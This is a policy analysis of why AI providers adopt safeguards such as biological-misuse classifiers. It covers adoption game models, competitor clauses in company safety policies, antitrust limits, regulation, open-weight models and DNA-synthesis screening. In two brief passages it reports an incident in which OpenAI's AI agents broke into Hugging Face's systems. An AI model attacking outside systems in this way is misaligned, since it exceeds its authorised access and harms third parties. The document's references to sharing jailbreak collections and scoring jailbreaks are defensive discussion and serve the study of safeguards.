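A adopts without waiting for anyone, which leads B to adopt, then C, then D. If B's private gain is 1.3 instead of 1.5, its total is 1.9 and it stays out. C's total is then 1.6 and D's is 1.0, so coverage stops at 25% instead of 100%. Someone surveying the four companies would see almost no change in their attitudes. A campaign for adoption should therefore look for the company next in line to adopt, which may be neither the most enthusiastic nor the most stubborn.

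### Reasons to adopt alone

Provider A in that example adopts because of its private gain, which decides how much any provider depends on the others. Call this gain g. Adding it to the four-provider game changes the condition for adopting to

j > (2 − g)/(5 − d)

The table gives the chance that the other three will all join which a provider needs before it adopts.

| Gain from taking rivals' customers (d) | No private gain | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
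|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | none is enough | 100% | 50% |

If the private gain g is at least 2 and d is below 5, a provider adopts regardless of what it expects the others to do. Even a smaller private gain can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which universal adoption is stable.

Reputation is one source of such gains. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, suggests that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff more easily. The company may also be ahead of future regulation and have more influence over how governments write it.

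In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes recruitment as a way to spread good practice (Amodei, 2026). New employees who joined because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, which then, he says, "almost without fail" take more interest in it. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He has an interest in this account being true, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. The effect is more plausible for a visible practice, such as publishing a risk report, than for the strictness of a classifier, which a job applicant can't easily check.

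Liability is a second reason. A provider whose model helped an attacker could argue that its own safeguards would have made no difference, since the attacker would have used another model. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could claim that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Some courts still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be. If courts treated AI providers the same way, pointing to another unguarded model would be a poor defence.

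Williams and colleagues add that a company is especially exposed to liability if it recognises a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor, because it can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. This should make adoption hard to reverse, but it could also discourage a cautious legal department from acknowledging the risk. The liability argument is still largely theoretical, and Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis.

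Providers must weigh these gains against the costs, including the cost of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its advanced models during training and testing uses computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. That system is more elaborate because it investigates what AI agents do with software tools, so a classifier for chatbot requests should need less computing. Even a much lower figure could matter to a small company with thin margins.

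The providers with the strongest private reasons to adopt safeguards are probably large companies that host their own models and sell to other businesses, because they have reputations to lose and assets worth suing for. A developer that publishes weights gets less from a classifier that private users can leave out, and it may never learn who used its model. Non-adoption is therefore likely to cluster among the models that an attacker can run unobserved, much as vaccine refusal clusters among neighbours. The low refusal rates of open-weight models in BioTIER fit this pattern. A forecast that treats every provider as equally likely to hold out will overstate coverage among these models, where it matters most.

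### What Anthropic has promised to do regardless of rivals

Some companies have published policies for managing catastrophic risks that include a competitor clause, in which the company states how it expects its safeguards to depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed one. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

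The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing biological safeguards are in the first group. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and ongoing searches for jailbreaks. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to a wider range of uses.

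In the four-provider game, Anthropic has already adopted and has said it will stay. But the commitment has limits. It sets the first Constitutional Classifiers as a fixed minimum, while attackers improve. Anthropic can also keep a classifier without running it on every route, as the eleven-month gap on the contractors' platforms showed. And the commitment covers only chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the February 2026 rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, so the policy does not guarantee that Anthropic will keep the nuclear classifier tested with the NNSA.

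Stricter measures belong to the second group. For the more advanced biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that could stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

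An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors affect what it does.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
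| Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second commitment takes effect only if all the relevant competitors qualify. If each of three competitors had an independent 80% chance of producing the evidence, all three would do so 51% of the time. One secretive company could prevent the commitment from taking effect even if its safeguards were excellent. The third commitment, which is the most relevant to a shared classifier, requires only one better competitor. A provider that built a clearly better biological classifier and offered it cheaply would oblige Anthropic to make a serious attempt to match it.

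The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic may be close to that point. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects of future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has probably not met it. If such a model is imminent, the first two situations in the table become relevant, but neither seems likely to apply. The leading models of three companies were within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index, which makes a clear lead hard to establish, and evidence about every competitor's safeguards would be at least as hard to get.

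According to Williams and Freund, the old version of Anthropic's policy started with strong requirements for future models, and a footnote let Anthropic lower them if a competitor lacked equivalent measures. The rewritten policy starts with Anthropic's current protections and adds the stricter ones if competitors adopt them too, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Both versions are conditional, but they could lead to very different results if every provider copied them. If four providers each adopt unless another fails to, all four will adopt, but if each waits for the others to adopt first, none will. These are the two stable outcomes of the four-provider game, and the default in each company's policy helps decide between them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But on balance they prefer an honest policy to promises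 that a company wouldn't keep, and they stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI's clause lets the company weaken safeguards that start out strong. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

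OpenAI is now revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision on 18 August, after the break-in by OpenAI's agents and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. In its own announcement, OpenAI promises better coverage of training and internal use but doesn't mention the competitor clause. Anyone relying on the 2025 wording will need to check whether the revision kept it.

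Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 took competitors' models into account in some way. The table gives the versions they examined for the remaining four companies.

| Company | Version | How competitors' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Says some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them; may adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
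| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

These passages differ in force. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed that line in September. Meta's definition goes further than it first appears to, because if two equally capable models could each help with an attack, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

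### The companies' defence

The companies mainly argue that a safeguard achieves little once a similar model is available without it. OpenAI makes this point about its own safeguards in its framework, and Anthropic's former clause described the added risk from lowering safeguards as small. Kunreuther and Heal's airline has the same reason not to screen bags when its partners don't. Williams and colleagues describe a precedent in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But unlike most AI developers, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

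Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and colleagues add a reason that isn't in the policies: safeguards take money and time, and a company that pays for them alone may lose business to one that doesn't. In the game, that company is the provider whose payoff is −2.

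The first argument is strongest for determined attackers, who will find the one unguarded model whatever the other providers do. But it holds only if nearly everyone stopped by a classifier succeeds elsewhere. In the earlier illustrative mix of casual and determined attackers, guarding three of four models prevented 63% of attempts and 15% of the harm. The public would lose all of that protection if the three providers dropped their safeguards because the fourth had none.

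A company that wants to use such a clause responsibly therefore needs an estimate of displacement, and nobody has published one for refused AI users. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

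The evidence on the third condition is mixed. On BioTIER's plain questions, a second permissive model added almost nothing to the first. But BioTIER did not test long projects, in which one model might be better at planning and another at interpreting results.

Other harms fit the defence even less well. If a model gives bad health advice, the harm grows with the number of users, and a competitor's equally bad model doesn't reduce that harm. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because another airline had killed more passengers.

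### The race to the bottom

If companies measure their safeguards against the least careful competitor, that competitor sets the standard for all of them. One company's weak release could lead several others to relax at once. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer limits the damage but still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose four providers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and then one drops to 50%. Average protection falls to 84%. If the other three then drop to 55%, each is still more protective than the first, but the average falls to 54%. A patient attacker gains little from this second drop, since the weakest provider already blocked only 50% of requests. Someone who picks a provider at random and gives up after one refusal is almost three times as likely to succeed as before the others relaxed.

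Standards can also erode slowly. Each company may find that its own change adds only a little to the total risk, and the next company then takes the new total as its starting point. Ten successive 5% increases raise the total by 63%. No single decision would look reckless, and Williams and colleagues warn that the increase might go unnoticed if no regulator tracks the total.

A credible threat of quick retaliation could still keep every provider using the safeguard. A company that will drop its safeguard when a rival defects threatens to take away the rival's advantage. If the providers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma with d = 4 every quarter for two years, universal adoption earns each of them 3 × 8 = 24. A defector earns 4 a quarter until the others respond by dropping their classifiers, and nothing afterwards, so defecting earns more only if they take more than six quarters to respond.

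The threat of retaliation works only on a provider that values the shared protection. A provider that would gain nothing from universal adoption will defect anyway, and retaliating against it only harms the public. Providers also have to see what their rivals do before they can retaliate, and they can easily miss a fall in refusals like the two that BioTIER's retest found.

Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. To use its clause correctly, a company must determine that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues explain how each step can fail. Companies struggle to measure even their own models, rivals keep some safeguards secret, and commercial pressure pushes companies towards the convenient answer. If each of four companies has a 5% chance every quarter of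 wrongly concluding that a rival has defected, the chance that at least one relaxes its safeguards by mistake within two years is 81%. The others may then respond to what has become a real defection.

### What companies have done without waiting

Providers' written policies do not fully predict their behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each went beyond what the competitor provisions in their policies required. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had clarified in April that its policy left it free to pause whenever it thought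 a pause appropriate, whether or not the policy called for one.

Both companies accepted a delay their rivals could exploit, which is some evidence that private reasons can outweigh the loss of business. The evidence is stronger for risks a company may itself create than for misuse by strangers. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company, when it was certain to be blamed. A provider whose model answers one dangerous question may never be identified, so it has a weaker private reason to install a biological classifier.

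## Choosing how to raise adoption, or what to do without it

A provider with little reason of its own to install a biological classifier may still do so if the classifier is cheap, if its rivals join, or if a law or an important customer requires it. Which of these to pursue depends on whether the safeguard is meant to stop people who give up after one refusal or people who search for a provider without it.

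### Whom to recruit first

Suppose every capable provider except X, Y and Z has a perfect classifier. As in the earlier example, a model's help is worth the number of points it scores above a danger line of 80, and a provider's weight is the chance that a blind attacker tries it next.

| Holdout | Score | Value of its help | Weight | Share of the help to one-try attackers that ends if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
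| X | 85 | 5 | 25% | 38% |
| Y | 95 | 15 | 5% | 23% |
| Z | 93 | 13 | 10% | 39% |

If an attacker knows the market, they will use Y. Recruiting X, the largest of the three, makes no difference to that attacker, even if Z joins too. Recruiting Y cuts the value of the attacker's best option from 15 to 13, and recruiting Z as well cuts it to 5.

For biological misuse, the order of priority is therefore Y, Z, X, although Y has the fewest users. Persuading Y alone achieves little because Z is almost as good, so a campaign should approach both at once. For fake images made on impulse, X and Z come first and Y can wait.

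The permissive models in BioTIER's tests included open-weight ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Moonshot can no longer add safeguards to copies that people have downloaded, so the useful time to discuss safeguards with the company is before it releases its next model.

### Making the classifier cheaper to adopt

In the four-provider game, adopting cost 2 units, and a provider had to be 74% confident that each rival would join before it would join itself. If shared tools halve the cost, 58% is enough. But if a holdout gains 4 units from customers its rivals turn away, it must be certain that every rival will join, even at half the cost. Cheaper tools help willing providers that are short of money or staff, but not providers that attract customers by being permissive.

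The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-documented arrangement for sharing safeguards, in which only its members take part. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as people trying to misuse models, and dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons.

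The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that, by February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop resources for biology requests that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes, including test datasets and guidance on what models should answer. The update does not mention a common classifier.

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any startups or smaller companies. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made some of the models that refused least in BioTIER, are not members either.

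The agreement therefore mainly improves the block rate, E, of companies that already have safeguards, and does little to raise coverage, c. With 70% coverage and a 95% block rate, a classifier stops 29% of attackers who try three times. Raising the block rate to 99% increases that to 33%, while raising coverage to 80% instead increases it to 44%.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Sharing more widely makes leaks more likely, and a leaked collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. A classifier is safer to share than the jailbreaks used to train it, though anyone with a copy could study its weaknesses.

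Small providers also need to know which flaws to repair first. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* scores jailbreaks on a common scale by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of task they cover, and how easy they are to use and to find. The scale applies only to cyberattacks, and the Forum is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026. A version for biology would let a provider with two safety engineers use the judgement of companies that have hundreds.

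### Pledges that take effect together

Providers that fear adopting alone can promise to install the classifier on a set date if enough others promise the same. In the four-provider game, a pledge that takes effect only if all four sign is safe to sign, because no signatory can end up bound to adopt alone. A provider that refuses also gains no customers, since its rivals then install nothing and turn nobody away. This kind of pledge can work even in the prisoner's dilemma, if the signatories keep their word and can check on each other.

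However, a single provider indifferent to the harm can veto it. A lower trigger removes the veto but gives each provider a reason to stay out and take the customers whom the signatories refuse. The table shows this trade-off for ten equally popular and capable providers with a perfect classifier. In the last row, the temptation to stay out lowers each provider's chance of signing from 90% to 80%.

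| The pledge takes effect if | Chance that each provider signs | One-try attackers stopped, on average | Chance that all ten adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sign | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| At least eight sign | 90% | 85% | 35% |
| At least eight sign | 80% | 59% | 11% |

Even in the last row, the lower trigger stops more casual attackers than the unanimous pledge does. For attackers who will find the one unguarded provider, only the final column matters, and it shows the unanimous pledge is three times as likely to succeed. A pledge about fake images should therefore have a low trigger, while one about biological weapons should require every capable provider to sign before it takes effect.

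The companies may soon have a place to negotiate such terms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. If it admits only the three founders, it will have the same gap in coverage as the Forum.

### How far antitrust law allows rivals to agree

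Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. US courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that slower progress reduces the value of what they pay for.

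The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By the same reasoning, a provider could install a classifier on its own, and any number of providers could lobby for a law that requires one. An agreement to install it together is more open to an antitrust challenge, because it takes a choice away from biologists whom the classifier wrongly refuses. Even so, it restricts competition far less than an industry-wide slowdown would.

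In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters saying whether they would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a Supreme Court case that a society of engineers lost after defending its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. A third suggested that a standards organisation might address safety concerns within existing law. Many of these experts think existing law can accommodate some joint slowdowns. If so, a shared filter should be easier to defend.

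The Just Security article is less confident. It argues that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason, and that company lawyers therefore stop engineers from contacting their counterparts at other companies. The FTC and the Department of Justice added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, though they have since asked for comments on what new ones should cover. The article adds that guidance from federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the September lawsuit came from private plaintiffs. Its authors have an interest, since they helped to develop the bill they recommend.

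That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which two senators, one from each party, introduced in July alongside two House members. It would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce listed risks, including substantial help with biological weapons. "Assistance" includes software and data, so giving a rival a classifier should qualify. An agreement to limit the use of AI would also be exempt, only if the companies first sent the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. Courts could still stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

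Federal officials have turned against an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC chair doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. In October, the administration expressed similar doubts about the companies' request for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

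A shared classifier may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave companies room for joint safety work, and the Forum's members have shared safeguards under existing law since 2025. But according to Just Security, antitrust agencies often take months to give an opinion. That delay is tolerable for a pledge that will last for years, but too long for a jailbreak spreading this week. Antitrust law matters most for biological misuse, where the last provider may join only as part of an agreement. Where harm falls in proportion to coverage, each provider can act alone and the public benefits immediately.

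### What governments require

A law can bind providers that would not sign a voluntary pledge, so it is most useful where a single holdout can make the other providers' safeguards ineffective. It also stops a holdout from taking customers from its rivals by offering a more permissive version, because no provider covered by the law may offer one. The table lists the main rules relevant to biological misuse.

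| Rules | What they require | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents | Covered; the Act's open-source exemption stops at this level |
| US federal: White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing by law; six companies promise controls and audits | No legal duty |
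| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and report critical incidents | Covered if the developer is large enough |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | Services for the public in mainland China must prevent illegal content, and many must pass a security assessment | Covers public services built on them, not downloads abroad |

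None of these rules requires a particular classifier or a minimum block rate. The EU's rules come closest, because they make developers reduce the risk as well as describe it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists biological weapons among the risks to address. The EU's rules also apply to foreign developers that offer a model in the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate others.

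California's law applies to models starting at 10²⁶ training calculations and reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Thresholds like these miss developers that reach the same ability with less training or on a smaller budget, and one of them could well be the weakest link. The law also may not last. A draft bill in Congress would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

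China also published a safety framework in 2025 that warns about AI and biological weapons, but it is only guidance. A Chinese company can meet its domestic obligations by filtering its own chatbot and still publish the same model's weights worldwide without the filters.

The federal accord is a promise that creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Their companies are to monitor risks that include biosecurity, check internally that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord includes Musk's xAI, which is not a member of the Forum.

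The government's vetting of new models before release is optional too. The White House does not plan to publish its vetting framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it tests biological safeguards. Yet the government can act forcefully. It placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days because of their cyber capabilities, Just Security reports.

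### What can still be done about open weights

Even a law that covers open-weight developers can't make a classifier work on a private copy. Refusal training offers limited help because users can cheaply undo it with further training, as Just Security notes. The remaining options are to leave dangerous material out of the training data, delay publishing the weights, or not publish them.

A regulator or a campaign can focus these options on the few developers close to the frontier of capability, because most of the harm comes from the first release at each new level. Once one capable model is available for download, a second of equal ability gives a determined attacker little that is new.

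In the earlier model of people who look for help and gradually lose interest, safeguards prevent more attempts when the open-weight equivalent of a guarded model takes longer to arrive. Full adoption by hosted providers prevents 17% of the first year's attempts if the gap is five months and 65% if it is twelve.

The gap depends partly on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another's. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have used deceptive accounts to distill American models and then released the resulting models as open weights. The original model's safeguards don't reliably carry over to the copy. The Forum's director testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months, partly because of distillation. Stopping distillation could do more to prevent biological misuse than adding a classifier at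 another hosted provider, if it restored even half of the lost time. The director said antitrust concerns had also kept Forum members from discussing how to counter distillation.

### Hosts, customers and insurers

Companies sometimes adopt a safeguard because someone they depend on requires it, as happened with email. For years, the owners of internet domains could publish records that let a receiving service check whether a message really came from the domain it named. Many didn't, because most of the benefit went to other people, who received fewer forged messages. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring these records from anyone who sent their users more than about 5,000 messages a day. Senders that refused risked having their mail rejected. Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages.

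In the adoption game's terms, the two companies raised each sender's private gain from adopting until adopting was worthwhile whatever other senders did. They could do this because bulk senders had no other way to reach people with Gmail and Yahoo addresses. The 65% figure measures coverage rather than harm, and a scammer can still register a new domain and authenticate it properly.

Cloud companies could similarly refuse to host a capable model without a classifier. They have some leverage because the largest open-weight models need dozens of specialised processors. But a provider that one host turns away can move to another, so hosts face a weakest-link problem too. If they agreed to refuse the same provider, that could count as a boycott, and the July bill expressly excludes boycotts from its protection for sharing information and assistance, so each host would have to set its terms independently.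 A host that only rents out machines also sees less of what runs on them than one that serves the model itself.

Large customers and insurers have narrower influence. A bank or government department can demand evidence of a tested classifier before it signs a contract, and an insurer can charge more for liability cover if a company lacks one. This pressure works on companies that want such contracts and have assets to insure, but not on a small laboratory that gives its model weights away. It therefore suits harms for which each additional provider that adopts the safeguard helps.

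### Screening orders for DNA

A safeguard can also act after the model has answered. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen may still need custom DNA, which specialised companies make to order. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

Suppliers began to do this voluntarily. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, and this is the figure usually cited. It is old, and capacity is a poor measure of coverage for the same reason that a chatbot's share of users is. The remaining 20% may include most of the small suppliers, where a refused customer would go next. Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, are another route.

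Screening can also fail where it is used. In a test MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders they should have stopped. The researchers designed the orders to be hard to catch, so the result doesn't measure everyday performance, but a serious attacker would also make orders hard to catch.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. It wants more than 80% of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers are lax, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

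If the first two targets are taken as c = 0.8 and E = 0.9, a random supplier would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time. The chance that every supplier stops the order falls to 37% for someone who tries three suppliers and 4% for someone who tries ten. On these numbers, 80% coverage is not a threshold.

DNA orders have one advantage over chatbot requests. They involve a payment and a delivery address, so a refusal can lead the police to a person. Let r be the chance that a refused order leads to the buyer's arrest. Someone who keeps ordering from random suppliers until one delivers or the police arrive is stopped with probability

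P = rcE/(1 − cE + rcE)

With cE at 0.72, P is zero if refusals have no consequences, 20% if one in ten leads to an arrest, and 56% if half do. This is the LoJack effect, in which each further attempt adds to the risk of arrest. If r stays at one half, P is 29% at 50% coverage, 56% at 80%, and 82% at 100%, when every supplier screens. Protection rises faster as coverage grows, but no critical level appears.

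All of this depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers are lax, which is why Monrad and colleagues made uncertainty one of their targets. A buyer who knows of one supplier that never screens can place a single order there without risk. The legal measures now under discussion could make such suppliers easier to identify. If researchers with public funding may buy only from suppliers that comply, they need a way to find out which ones do, and an attacker could use the same information to find those that don't. Partial coverage then loses its value unless the rules are extended to every supplier.

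### From voluntary screening to law

The new US policy on DNA screening covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. A bill to do this, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers, submit to audits and support checks for dangerous orders spread over several suppliers. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000. If inspectors had a one in ten chance of catching a violation, the expected fine would be at most $75,000, and a supplier that could save more than that by not screening might take the risk. The bill also makes compliance a condition of selling to customers with federal funding, and losing all of those customers would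 be a stronger deterrent.

Senator Cotton's office says three large suppliers endorse the bill: Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. Companies that already pay for screening gain when their competitors have to pay for it too. A provider with a classifier might welcome a law requiring one for the same reason.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and names gridlock in Congress as an obstacle in the United States. Hopkins also suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. But being shut out of a large market hurts a DNA supplier, which has to deliver a physical product to a paying customer, much more than it hurts a developer that publishes model weights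 for free.

### Combining two incomplete layers

If AI classifiers and DNA screening would each stop half of all attacks on their own, only a quarter of attacks would get past both, provided that people who get past the first layer are no better than others at getting past the second. Persistent people are likely to get past both, so the true share is probably higher.

The earlier mixed population of 100 attackers, five of whom search until they find a gap, shows how much this matters. In this example, the harm weights stay the same, and each attacker is as persistent with DNA suppliers as with AI providers. The example also assumes that 90% of AI providers have a perfect classifier, DNA suppliers meet the 2030 targets, and every attack needs both a model's help and a DNA order.

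| Safeguards in place | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| AI classifiers only | 22% |
| DNA screening only, refusals have no consequences | 14% |
| Both, refusals have no consequences | 25% |
| DNA screening only, half of refusals lead to arrest | 58% |
| Both, half of refusals lead to arrest | 66% |

Simple multiplication would have put the third row at 33%, but the actual figure is lower because the same five searchers get past both layers and cause most of the harm. A second layer of the same kind adds only three points to the first, while a layer that makes repeated tries dangerous adds 44 points because it works on the people the classifier can't stop.

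The harm weights and the arrest rate are invented, and assuming that half of refusals lead to an arrest is probably optimistic. Even if only one in ten does, the two layers together prevent about 40% of the harm. Some attacks would not need custom DNA, so screening would not stop them.

### Whether defences belong mainly outside the models

Some biosecurity experts would put most of the effort outside AI models. They reason that a safeguard on a model helps only until someone releases an equivalent model without one, while disease surveillance, vaccines and good ventilation work wherever the attacker found help, and also protect against natural outbreaks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has roughly this balance, with one chapter on prevention, which covers AI models, biological data and DNA screening, and four on detection, attribution, response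 and resilience.

The protection curves support part of this argument. Once determined attackers have an unguarded model, the money for another hosted classifier would probably do more against them if it were spent at a DNA supplier or in a surveillance laboratory. These defences also help in proportion to what a country spends on them, and they don't require every AI company to agree.

But the outer defences take years to build and have gaps of their own. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe DNA screening as a stopgap and note that the technology for making DNA is becoming more accessible. A classifier can start working within weeks and stop an unskilled person before any pathogen exists, whereas surveillance detects an outbreak only after people are infected. Even a few months' delay from the classifier is useful while the outer defences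 are incomplete.

The balance is different for other kinds of misuse. Making a fake image to harass someone requires no laboratory or supplier, and the image does harm as soon as other people see it. Websites can take it down later, but the image generator is the last place where anyone can stop it from being made.
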